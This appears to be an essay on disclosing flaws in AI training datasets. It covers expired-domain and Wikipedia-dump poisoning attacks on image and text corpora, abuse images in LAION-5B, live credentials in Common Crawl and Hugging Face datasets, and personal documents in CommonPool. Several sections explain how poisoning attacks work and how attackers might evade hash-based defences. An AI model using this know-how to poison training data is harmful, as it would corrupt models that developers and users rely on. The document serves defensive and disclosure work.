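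Six of the ten datasets added hashes, and only two groups were responsible for them. LAION maintains four of the six, and researchers at Google, where several of the finders worked, had made the two Conceptual Captions datasets. COYO's makers also discussed the flaw with the team, but Carlini and colleagues don't list COYO or VGG Face among the datasets that added cryptographic hashes. LAION-5B had already come with a hash, but LAION had computed it from the text of the address and caption, so it didn't protect the image.

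Publishing hashes isn't enough, because the scripts people use to download a dataset may not check them. PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before anyone reported the flaw, but neither has an official download tool, so people use scripts written by others. The team examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset and found that only one per dataset checked the hashes. The PubFig script did so only if the user ran a second program afterwards.

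For the larger datasets, img2dataset was the obvious place for the check, so the team wrote an option for it that compares each image with its SHA-256 hash. The tool's changelog on GitHub lists hash verification as new in version 1.41.0, with thanks to Carlini and another contributor, Georgios Smyrnis. This part of the disclosure was the most like an ordinary software fix, since the finders wrote a patch, the tool's maintainer released it, and users could install it. The team also put a backup of hashes in public storage for the datasets it had original or nearly original copies of.

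A hash can only be used to check an image against the copy it was computed from, so someone must have kept copies from before any attack. This need has no close equivalent in software. The team had a 2018 download of CC3M, but the original files for LAION-400M were gone, so its hashes presumably come from a later download. Those hashes can be used to detect whether an image has changed since that download, but not whether it was still the original then. Hashes also don't protect against images that were already harmful when the maintainer first collected them.

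LAION (2024) says it computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. It describes them as MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, two older types, whereas Carlini and colleagues refer to SHA-256. Cryptographers can create two files that share an MD5 or SHA-1 hash. But a domain buyer would have to match the hash of an image that somebody else made, which is harder, and no practical way of doing that is known. MD5 should therefore stop the attack in the study, although SHA-256 is the better choice. LAION later also used the hashes to search its lists for known images of child abuse.

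The disclosure mostly followed the standard sequence of private reports, a suggested fix and then publication, though Carlini and colleagues give no date for their reports and mention no agreed embargo. It differed for users, because neither the researchers nor the maintainers had a list of people who had already downloaded the images. In a public warning in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, the abstract of a workshop talk, Carlini called the attack "trivial" and said it could have reached anyone who had used LAION-400M in the past six months. Strictly, this applies only to people who downloaded the images in those months, since these domain purchases could not affect older copies.

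### What hash checking costs

A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all. Website owners often resize or crop pictures, replace them with sharper versions, or save them in a different format. A person would call the result the same picture, but the download tool discards it because the hash no longer matches.

Carlini and colleagues measured this loss on CC3M by comparing their 2018 copy with a new download in 2023:

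- The original dataset had 3.3 million images.
- 2.9 million were still online, so a user who didn't check hashes would lose about 12%.
- 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, so a user who did check would lose about 67%.

The check alone therefore removes 1.8 million images, very few of which an attacker could have replaced. In 2022, an attacker with $10,000 could have bought control of about 0.11% of CC3M, or roughly 3,600 images. By that estimate, a user discards about 500 changed images for every one that such an attacker might have replaced. A richer attacker could have replaced more, but most of the rejected images would still be harmless.

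Someone who downloads from a new list straight away would lose less than someone who uses a five-year-old one. But people keep using old lists, and CC3M had the second-most monthly downloads in the study, after CC12M.

A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like, so a resized copy gets the same or nearly the same value. COYO-700M includes these hashes. They are useful for spotting accidental changes, such as a website replacing the picture with an advertisement. They are much weaker against deliberate attacks, because the tolerance that allows for resizing also lets an attacker adjust a harmful image until its hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues concluded that stopping the attack without losing so much data would need a new kind of defence.

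The maintainer could also store the images and distribute them directly, as the makers of the photo collection YFCC100M did. This would close the gap completely but bring back the storage costs and legal problems that led maintainers to publish lists instead. The paper also suggests public logs of what maintainers distribute, but these would not stop websites from changing their images.

### The reviewers' objection

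The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, with a summary of its reviews. The reviewers valued the measurements and accepted that the attack was practical, but complained that it worked only where "standard integrity protection measures" were missing. In their view, the attack neither broke an existing defence nor revealed a new kind of weakness. They also wanted more discussion of how to prevent such attacks at scale.

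The authors agreed that the attack depends on missing protection, but replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. They compared the attack with SQL injection, a common attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form. Programmers have long known how to prevent SQL injection completely, but many still don't, so researchers keep reporting it. The authors added that three new datasets, which they did not name, had come out without hashes even after the preprint.

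For the purposes of disclosure, the paper's argument is stronger, because a vulnerability doesn't have to be new to science to be worth reporting. CERT/CC notified the developers of thousands of Android apps with faulty encryption checks, though those apps, too, lacked only a standard protection. The three later datasets suggest that even a prominent published warning did not lead everyone to change how they released their data.

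The comparison with SQL injection is weaker than it looks, however, because preventing SQL injection takes a programmer little effort, while checking hashes would have made a CC3M user discard two thirds of the dataset. The authors make this point themselves later in their reply, where they say that LAION-400M's makers offered the hashes as an option because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. This also weakens the case of the reviewers, who treated hash checking as a routine measure that maintainers had neglected, even though for a list of web images it means losing much of the data.

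### Whether anyone checks today

img2dataset still does not check images against the maintainer's hashes by default. According to its page on PyPI, the main site for distributing Python software, the current version, 1.47.0, computes a SHA-256 hash of each image and stores it with the download, but compares it with the maintainer's hash only if the user asks. The documentation recommends the comparison to anyone who wants to be "extra safe", but warns that it also rejects some good images.

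By contrast, img2dataset skips images by default when a website signals that it doesn't want them used for AI, though users can turn this off. The maintainer has therefore been willing to make users lose some images by default. Hash checking probably loses many more, which may be why it is off by default.

LAION's position is similar. It says the hashes in Re-LAION-5B, the cleaned version it released in August 2024, "ensure" that no unknown images can enter a training set assembled from the dataset's links. That is true only for users who turn the comparison on. The main English list was still popular in May 2026, when its Hugging Face page showed 1,781 downloads in the previous month. These are downloads of the list, not the images, so they can't be compared with the 2022 counts. The page had no dataset card, where maintainers normally explain how to use a dataset, so a new user would not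 have found instructions for checking hashes there.

Other researchers still build training sets from lists of links. *HQ-CLIP* (2025), for example, reports obtaining only 147 million of the 192 million image-caption pairs selected from CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion, because some links no longer worked. A developer who has already lost 23% of the data has an obvious reason not to turn on a check that would remove more. Many users may never face the choice directly, because they run a script somebody else wrote. The download script for DataComp, the project behind CommonPool, can also fetch other image datasets through img2dataset, according to its GitHub page.

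Maintainers have also started publishing lists of videos. LAION's *Open by default* describes a dataset of 1.3 billion video addresses from Common Crawl. LAION has downloaded 80 million of the videos. Most of the addresses are presumably on large video platforms, whose domains are unlikely to lapse, so expired domains should pose less risk than they do for images from millions of separate websites.

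A developer who never turned on the check could still compare the hashes that img2dataset stores by default with the maintainer's list later, without downloading the images again. This only works if both sides used the same type of hash. PyPI's example of checking a dataset uses MD5, so a user who follows it has to change the tool's default from SHA-256 before starting the download.

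## The Wikipedia snapshot disclosure

The second flaw that Carlini and colleagues reported allows frontrunning poisoning, in which an attacker times a short-lived malicious edit so that a Wikipedia dump captures it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, produces the dumps.

The Foundation hosts Wikipedia's text and runs the software that copies it, so unlike LAION or the researchers behind Conceptual Captions, it could repair the flaw without waiting for website owners or the developers of downloader tools. But it leaves article content almost entirely to volunteers, who also find the vandalism.

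### Why a dump keeps what editors remove

Few readers will see a false paragraph that an editor removes after five minutes, but if the software copied the article in that time, everyone who trains on the dump gets it. Editors remove most bad edits long before the next dump, so an ordinary vandal would need luck to get one included. Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could instead time the edit, because the software copied articles in a predictable order.

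Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site and offers the dumps instead, so most training sets with Wikipedia text depend on them. Wikipedia's share of the training data varies widely. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, Google's 2018 language model, but 1.5% of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it makes up 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3, a recent AI2 corpus. These shares understate Wikipedia's influence, because developers often give it extra weight in training. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, suggests that developers show a model the same articles several times.

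### A study without edits

The most accurate way to measure the flaw would have been to make bad edits and see how many ended up in a dump. The team thought this would be unethical and made no edits. It only downloaded official files, including the public record of edits from January 2021 to June 2022.

The team searched the comments on those edits for words editors use when undoing an edit, and assumed that each reversion removed the edit immediately before it. The vandalism was sometimes older, so the method underestimates how long reversions took. Even so, only half of the reversions on English Wikipedia came within about five minutes. About 32% took more than an hour, and 10% took more than a day.

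From these delays and the predictability of the dumps, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents into the dump. They meant the estimate to be conservative and allowed for unfavourable errors in their knowledge of when the software copied each article. However, they chose one setting in the calculation with hindsight, which makes the estimate somewhat less conservative.

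The estimate also leaves out Wikipedia's other defences. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals, and the authors concede that these measures would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. That seems right, since anyone who vandalised one article in fifteen would attract attention quickly. But a much smaller attack could still matter. Graf and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Souly and others in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model, regardless of the model's size.

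The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a dataset often used to train multilingual models. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of the 35, 22 were higher than the English figure, mainly because dumps of smaller Wikipedias were more predictable.

These figures are rougher than the English one. None of the authors was an active contributor to any Wikipedia, so they had to infer from samples which words indicated a reversion in each language. The lowest estimates may also be too low, because the method gives very small lower bounds for some Wikipedias with few edits. The overall pattern is still worrying, since multilingual datasets tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do. For example, Google trained multilingual BERT entirely on the 104 largest Wikipedias.

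### Copying articles in random order

Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes, one of which is to copy the articles in random order over a period long enough that an attacker can't predict when a given article will be copied. A bad edit then gets into the dump only if the software copies the article before an editor reverts the edit.

The paper puts the average time to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If a dump takes 24 hours, the chance that an article's turn falls within a particular 2.5-hour period is 2.5/24, or about 10.4%. The share of articles protected is therefore:

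1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896, or about 90%

Random order would not make things worse, even though the remaining 10.4% is higher than the 6.5% estimated for the existing system. The 6.5% is a cautious lower bound for an attacker who can predict the dump, while the 10.4% is a simple estimate for one who can't.

The calculation assumes that the copying order is unpredictable and that the copying is spread evenly over the whole 24 hours. It also assumes that editors notice the edit and that the attacker doesn't restore it from another account after editors remove it. The authors warn that the protection would be weaker if attackers restored their edits this way.

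The 2.5-hour average also looks too short. If 10% of reversions take at least a day, those alone add at least 2.4 hours to the average. Another 22% or so take between an hour and a day. If these took five hours on average, the overall average would be about 3.5 hours, even counting the slowest reversions as exactly one day. The protected share would then be about 85%. That would still be a large improvement, but "about 90%" is probably optimistic.

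Lengthening the dump to 48 hours would raise the share from 90% to about 95% if detection took 2.5 hours. Small Wikipedias take much less time to copy, and shuffling the articles achieves little if the software finishes before editors have had time to react. The Foundation would therefore have to slow those dumps down deliberately.

### Holding the dump back

The other fix is to copy the articles, wait, and correct the copy before releasing it. During the wait, the Foundation would apply reversions made by trusted editors. It could not accept changes from everyone, because an attacker could then use the waiting period to remove good text.

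Carlini and colleagues compared waiting five minutes with waiting one day. On English Wikipedia, editors would have reverted about 50% of bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so the longer wait would reduce the share left in the dump from about 50% to 10%.

The holding period looks like the better fix because it doesn't depend on keeping the order unpredictable, and an attacker could not get a bad edit back into the copy during the wait without a trusted account. A one-day delay should matter little to people who use a monthly dump. The hard part would be deciding whom to trust, since each of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions has its own rules and editor ranks.

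Both repairs depend on editors recognising a bad edit. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might gradually make changes that look fine to a person but affect a model. Editors may also accept an edit for good reasons. *Small edits, large models* (2026) documents how articles edited by a group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians influenced language models. According to the paper, those edits were factual, followed Wikipedia's policies and survived normal review. A holding period would leave them in place, and it should, because removing them would let the people who make the dump overrule Wikipedia's editors.

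### What Wikimedia did next

The team sent its analysis, and later its suggested repairs, to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the flaw before the paper came out. The paper does not report that Wikimedia agreed to adopt either repair or set a date for one. There appears to be no public record of a fix since then.

The Foundation has, however, rebuilt much of its dump system. Its engineers plan their work on Phabricator, a mostly public task tracker, and none of the reasons they give there for the rebuild concern vandalism. The goal of Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, which covers the first stage in 2023 and 2024, is to publish files with a delay of at most two days. A one-day holding period might have fitted within that limit, but the task doesn't mention one.

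Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* lists the aims of the next stage as guaranteeing levels of service and turning off the old XML export. In *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, also on Phabricator, the engineer responsible for the new export gave the main goals as simpler code and greater reliability. Another Phabricator discussion covers targets for completeness, correctness and freshness. Correctness there means catching errors in the dump data, so an exact copy of a vandalised article would probably count as correct.

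The engineers also replaced older checksums with SHA-256, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* describes. Users can use the checksum to confirm that a file arrived intact, but it doesn't detect vandalism that was already in the file.

The Foundation decided to release the new exports in January 2026, telling users they were more stable. It stopped producing mid-month dumps at the same time, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). This halves the number of dumps that could capture a bad edit, but each one stays the latest version for twice as long, so the security benefit is doubtful.

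Some users learned of the change only when a dump failed to appear. One complained that this had broken their work, and an engineer agreed that the Foundation should have announced the change first. Many people who depend on the dumps are not training AI models. One commenter on the task uses them to run a bot on Wikipedia, and would also need notice of a holding period.

The same person pointed out that the new exports had no equivalent of "pages-articles", a combined file that suits anyone who mainly wants article text. The engineer replied that the old system would continue to produce it. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads*, however, describes the old XML dumps in general as deprecated and directs users to the new exports. It doesn't mention random ordering or a holding period for either.

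The new exports may still have changed the risk by accident. They use a stored table of current page versions that the Foundation updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. The team measured the old system, so its percentages do not apply to the new one. The Foundation could also have made a change it did not publicise, since at least one task within the rebuild is restricted. But users have no public evidence that either system now keeps short-lived vandalism out.

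This result is weaker than the one for the expired domains, where six of the ten datasets added hashes. That is a little surprising, because neither Wikipedia repair would require users to discard two thirds of their data or remember to turn on a check. One likely reason is that the Foundation makes dumps for many purposes, most of which require a faithful copy of the site. Vandalism in that copy is mainly a problem for people who treat it as finished text. The finders also wrote the hash check for img2dataset themselves, but at Wikimedia they notified the maintainer and left the engineering to its staff.

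### Checks that developers can make themselves

Wikimedia Enterprise provides some of the information developers would need to screen edits. Its "credibility signals" for each article include the editor's experience and a model's estimate of how likely other editors are to revert the latest edit. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity are among the service's partners, according to Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026). Smaller developers can get some of the same data with a free account.

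The signals do not fix the vulnerability, and Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* describes them as neither filters nor judgements of good and bad edits. A simple cut-off would be risky. In its own example, the service estimates a 72% chance that an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics will be reverted, although the editor had made 1,632 previous edits and was trying to simplify a table. A developer who rejected everything above 50% would have discarded that version of the article over what looks like routine tidying.

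Developers could also create their own holding period. The full-history files contain past versions of each article, so a developer could wait for a later release and use it to find text that editors removed soon after the earlier one. This takes more work than downloading a single file, and every developer would have to repeat it, whereas the Foundation could do it once for everyone.

### Why neither repair works for Common Crawl

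The fixes for Wikipedia work because most vandalism there is temporary and editors are trying to remove it. Neither is generally true of the web pages in Common Crawl. A page's owner can leave harmful text up for years, so copying pages in random order would not avoid it. A holding period would not help either, because Common Crawl would have no editors' corrections to apply.

Common Crawl also has no trusted original to compare a page with. LAION can record the hash of an image it collected and reject later changes, but Common Crawl's purpose is to collect whatever is on the page now, and honest owners often rewrite their pages. Carlini and colleagues point out that there is no realistic limit on how much a page might change between visits, so a large change is not a sign of an attack. They call any choice of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best".

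*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* suggests that developers could look for agreement between sites, for example by using an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many of them. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. But this would also remove honest material that appears in only one place, such as a hobbyist's instructions for building a bread oven, and pages like that provide much of a web crawl's value. The paper leaves the details to future work because the right test depends on how each developer processes the data.

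In practice, developers rely on automatic filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested how well these remove deliberately useless text, including pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. Two of Common Crawl's 2025 releases contained 36 pages from one such maze. The researchers searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents made from those releases and found one of the 36. FineWeb's language filter had rated its nonsense text as English with 98.5% confidence.

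One page among 443 million is a good result for the filters, but obvious nonsense should be easier to remove than a plausible false claim. Graf and colleagues studied text that outsiders can add to ordinary websites. They used simulations instead of posting on live sites, and found that some of the text would survive both crawling and filtering. Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, so even a perfect fix to Wikipedia's dumps would leave nearly all of that corpus without equivalent protection.

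## Disclosures of illegal images, passwords and personal data in datasets

Carlini and colleagues reported ways for bad content to get into a corpus. Other finders have reported harmful content already in datasets, including images of child sexual abuse, working passwords and pictures of passports. An ordinary advisory doesn't suit these cases, because a list of links to abuse images, or of files with working passwords, would also help people looking for that material.

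### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. Known images are ones that child-protection organisations have already identified and recorded as hashes. Thiel compared LAION's images with those records using tools that included Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which uses perceptual hashes. Thiel also used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new candidates that outside organisations later verified.

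The researchers did not look at abuse images, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported the images' web addresses to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which handles such reports in the United States, and to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity. C3P confirmed matches where it could. It also runs a system that finds known abuse images online and sends removal notices to the companies hosting them.

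News reports gave different totals. Fortune (2023) put the number of suspected images at more than 3,200, while Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reported over 1,000. The lower figure probably refers to the 1,008 links that Thiel had validated and that still worked in December 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the study had checked only a subset of the files and that there were likely thousands more images.

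### The argument over who should have known

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published. LAION (2023) called the withdrawal temporary. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of such material. It also took down every derived version it knew of and could reach, and urged users to delete their copies or remove the suspect links.

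LAION later complained that it had heard about the study from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for "many weeks or even months". LAION argued that people who find such problems should tell the responsible organisation before the press, as is normal for security flaws.

I think that complaint is fair.

 

LAION had no patch to write and took the dataset offline within a day of hearing about the links, so even a week's private notice would have let it withdraw the official copy before the public learned what was in it. Stanford was right to contact the child-protection organisations, because LAION could not remove images from other people's websites, but Stanford could have told LAION as well.

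Public chats on LAION's Discord server show that its leaders already knew the crawl might have picked up abuse images, according to a December 2023 article copied in the AI Incident Database. When a researcher asked there about illegal data, the reply was that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media.

LAION knew only that its filter was imperfect, not which links were bad, but it could have looked harder. It had computed hashes of its images in March 2023, after the poisoning study, and by December it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that keeps lists of known abuse images. It could have compared its hashes with the IWF's list without anyone opening a link, though this would probably have found very little, because the list later matched only 18 links.

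### Cleaning the list without opening the links

LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, after removing 2,236 links to suspected abuse images. It never inspected the links or the images. Instead, it collected hashes from three sources and compared them with its own:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Links matched in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
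| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

The work took about eight months, and LAION spent the first four gathering these lists. C3P's arrived in March and Thiel's main list in late April. The official copy was offline throughout, so the delay mostly inconvenienced researchers who wanted to use it.

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to abuse images known to C3P and the IWF, and says this refutes claims of many thousands. LAION estimates that about 1,228 of the links were already dead, since Stanford had found only 1,008 that worked. The number of working links may well have been close to Stanford's, but the evidence for an upper limit is weaker than LAION suggests. C3P and the IWF together supplied at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 of the removed links, nearly half, came only from Thiel's much shorter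 list.

One likely reason is that LAION used the charities' lists to look for exact copies, so it would have missed resized images that PhotoDNA could recognise. Also, no list can include images that nobody has reported yet. The count therefore includes only the links LAION could identify with the lists it had, and there may have been more.

LAION also had to help people clean older copies without publishing a list of abuse links. It let them compare the old dataset with the new one, Re-LAION-5B, and delete everything missing from the new one. Re-LAION-5B also leaves out about 65 million other links, so the comparison doesn't show which 2,236 were suspect. Users who clean their copies this way lose about 1% of the data.

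This is a good substitute for a normal advisory, but it works only if the user makes the comparison. By contrast, if a website deletes an abuse image, the link stops working in every copy of the list, cleaned or not. Neither fix removes image files that people have already downloaded. LAION was worried that about 1,000 well-known images were still online more than a year after it assembled the dataset.

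Models trained on the old data were also still available. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but wanted companies to withdraw "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway ML removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face the week Re-LAION-5B came out.

Some datasets contain the images themselves. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P)'s *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. C3P found nearly 680 images, about one in a thousand, that it knew or suspected were abusive or otherwise harmful to minors. It sent a removal notice to Academic Torrents, which had offered the dataset since June 2019, and the images are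 no longer available there.

Deleting the original web pages would not have removed the images from NudeNet, because its users downloaded the files from Academic Torrents. C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it checked, 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier or model. C3P recommended that distributors give users a way to report abusive content in datasets, which might have revealed this case sooner.

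### Working passwords in Common Crawl

A leaked password can also do harm wherever someone copies it, but the company that issued it can make every copy useless. Truffle Security, which searches for exposed credentials, has relied on this in two large disclosures. Most of the credentials it found were API keys, secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to online services. Someone who copies a key can often use the owner's account.

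*Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) described Truffle Security's scan of Common Crawl. The news site The Stack gives the exact count of keys and passwords as 11,908. The scan covered 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion web pages collected in December 2024, according to CPO Magazine's *Nearly 12,000 Live API Keys for AWS, MailChimp, and WalkScore Found*. The title of Leon's article goes further than the evidence, because Truffle Security did not scan DeepSeek's own training set, and a filter might have removed some of the pages before DeepSeek used them.

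Developers had written many of the keys into web forms and scripts that any visitor's browser could read, so these keys were already public before Common Crawl archived them. But the archive can preserve a key after the developer removes it from the live page, and it lets someone search billions of pages at once. About 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page, according to SC Media UK's *Common Crawl LLM Training Dataset Exposes Thousands of API Keys, Passwords*. Some software firms had used the same key on several clients' websites.

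Truffle Security notified the vendors and helped them fix the problem, according to TechRadar's *Private API keys and passwords found in AI training dataset*. That addressed the risk of someone using the keys. Leon also worried that models trained on such pages might learn to write secrets directly into code. Revoking the keys doesn't help with this because the pages still contain examples of bad programming, and preventing it would require filtering the corpus.

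### The 2026 scan of Hugging Face

In mid-2026 Truffle Security reported a much larger search. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes a scan of about 187 million files from public Hugging Face datasets. The scan found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The true number was probably higher, because only about 670,000 of roughly 815,000 dataset repositories finished scanning without errors.

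The later scan covered about nineteen times as much data and found about nineteen times as many credentials, so the rise from 12,000 to 221,303 doesn't mean that leaks had become much more common. The later scan also included large collections of source code, which are likely to contain more keys than ordinary web pages.

Many of the database logins seemed to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, and the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 megabytes. But one credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. Another 349 credentials were GitHub tokens, and 223 of these gave write access to all the code their owners could edit. An attacker could use such a token to put malicious code into software that other people install.

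The researchers had to use a credential briefly to find out whether it worked. They say they did so only to verify it and, in some cases, to read metadata such as the size of a database. They did not open the records, download files or change anything. Connecting to strangers' accounts was more intrusive than matching hashes, but without doing so they could not have told providers which keys were still dangerous.

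### Why revocation was the better repair

Ayrey found 44% of the credentials in more than one dataset, and 19,380 in ten or more. Most of these widely copied keys had passed through a few large collections. These included The Stack, a dataset of source code, which together with its copies contained 51,571 different working keys, and AI2's Dolma family, which contained 28,110.

In the most extreme case, someone pasted a key for the service Infura into a ChatGPT conversation. The conversation entered WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot logs, and other people copied it from there. The key ended up in 1,131 datasets, at 10,162 places in their files. Asking each maintainer to delete it would be slow and would miss private copies.

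Infura could instead stop accepting the key. The copies would remain but would stop working, because an online service checks a key each time someone tries to use it. Ayrey writes that revoking this key "at the source" would do nothing about the other copies. This presumably refers to deleting the original text, since the article later explains that a revoked key is harmless wherever it appears.

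Truffle Security could not realistically contact 221,303 owners one by one. It gave advance notice to the people and providers affected by the most serious leaks, and asked the providers with the most affected customers to revoke keys in bulk. Ayrey says the company was holding back publication until the most critical recipients confirmed they had received the warning. This resembles an embargo, although it protected customers' accounts rather than the datasets.

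The article withholds the keys, the file locations and the names of the people and companies involved. It also says that it names no datasets, but it names several large ones, including The Stack, Dolma and WildChat. Naming them seems acceptable because developers who train on them need to know that they contain secrets. The names also give attackers some help, but others can scan these public datasets, so withholding the names would not have protected the keys for long.

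Truffle Security also shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication. The platform already scanned new public uploads with TruffleHog, Truffle Security's search tool, and emailed the uploader when it found a working secret. Hugging Face's technology chief, Julien Chaumond, then wrote code that let TruffleHog also search the platform's new storage areas.

Ayrey blames part of the problem on people who receive these emails and do nothing, but many of them could not have revoked the keys. Every cloud and database credential the researchers could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher. An uploader can remove someone else's key from a dataset or try to warn its owner, but only the owner or the provider can revoke it. Sending the alerts to providers as well would probably get more keys revoked.

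Hugging Face can revoke its own access tokens when they leak, and does so automatically when Enterprise customers upload theirs to public repositories. The scan still found 787 working Hugging Face tokens, including 237 that could change models or datasets. Someone who stole one of those 237 could poison a dataset at its official source. Stolen API keys also played a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

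Ayrey does not say how many of the 221,303 credentials their providers had revoked by publication. Revoking a key can break any program that still depends on it, so a provider may be reluctant to cancel thousands at once without warning their owners. Revocation also cannot undo anything an attacker did with the key beforehand.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

Leaks of personal information are harder to repair, because no issuer can cancel most of that information. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues looked for personal information in DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions. In April 2025 they downloaded its smallest version, a random sample of 12.8 million entries (0.1% of the total). About a fifth of the images were no longer available.

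The team used software to read text in the images and flag possible names, identity numbers and documents, then checked the results by hand. It found credit cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, including some documents belonging to children.

CVs provided the clearest measurement. A keyword search found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed legible CVs or cover letters that were not obviously fake. The researchers matched 168 of these to real people by finding at least three identical details in an online profile or news article. Scaling up to the full dataset gives an estimate of about 168,000 such documents, with a likely range of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some documents and many people have no public profile to compare.

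Hong and colleagues also tested CommonPool's main privacy protection. Its curators had run a face detector over the images, and the standard download script blurs the faces it detected. In a random sample of 100,000 images, the team used Amazon's face detector to look for faces that the curators' detector had missed. The team confirmed 854 images with real human faces and no blurring. That implies roughly 109 million such images in the full dataset, and the paper gives a range of 100 to 119 million.

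Most of those faces were small and may be hard to recognise, so the number overstates how many people a stranger could identify from the picture alone. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed children. A caption can also identify someone whose face the script has blurred.

The researchers could publish totals safely, but real examples might have led readers to the people concerned. They therefore replaced personal details, paraphrased captions and added some false information to their examples, then checked that searching for the altered text didn't bring up the originals. This is stricter than ordinary redaction, which often leaves enough wording for a search engine to find the source.

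### What the maintainers could do

Before the audit, CommonPool's curators had written in its documentation that the dataset was "highly likely" to contain sensitive material, and had described it as a research resource. They had also tried to filter out explicit content. It is unclear whether the auditors sent them the findings privately, or whether the curators changed the dataset afterwards.

The audit examined one entry in a thousand, so it could not have given the curators a complete list of entries to delete. They could remove the 168 confirmed CVs but would have to search the other 99.9% themselves. They could more easily run another face detector and publish the locations of any additional faces for the script to blur. That would protect people in future downloads made with the standard settings, but users can turn the blurring off, and earlier downloads would not change.

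Human Rights Watch made LAION's task easier by giving it 399 specific links that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed the problem for only some of them but removed every matching link as a precaution. Deleting a few harmless entries barely affects a dataset of billions, so maintainers have little reason to demand proof for each reported link.

Individuals can also search for their data in CommonPool and request its removal, using a tool made by Spawning AI and offered by Hugging Face. Few will think to use it, because they first have to suspect that their documents are in a dataset they have probably never heard of. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a LAION author replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. The website could stop new downloads, but LAION could have removed the link without waiting for the website to act.

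Removing the original may not be enough. The audit traced one social security number to a document that the person had apparently posted on social media. CommonPool linked to a copy on a different image-hosting site, so deleting the post would not have broken that link.

Issuers can invalidate some of the documents without changing the corpus. A bank can cancel a credit card number, which makes every copy useless for payments, much as a provider can revoke an API key. A government can replace a passport, but the old one still shows the holder's name, photograph and date of birth. For faces, medical histories and home addresses, the remaining option is to find and delete as many copies as possible.

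## Who is told: maintainers, hosts, coordinators and AI developers

No single contact point reaches everyone who holds a copy of a training corpus, so a finder who wants copies deleted has to notify the holders separately. Someone who finds a poisoned page in a Common Crawl snapshot may have to tell Common Crawl, the makers of FineWeb and other derived datasets, the platforms that host those datasets, and developers who have already trained on them. Each can fix only the data or models it controls. If one of them ignores the report or keeps it private, people further downstream may never hear about it.

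### How to reach the maintainers

The Wikimedia Foundation has the most developed procedure. According to its *Reporting security bugs*, a finder can email a dedicated security address or fill in a private form on Phabricator. Staff decide whether the report is a security issue, try to reproduce it and give it a priority. Someone then adds a patch, another person reviews it, and the Foundation installs it on its own servers. The Foundation normally makes the ticket public when it releases the fix. It credits the finder but pays no bounties.

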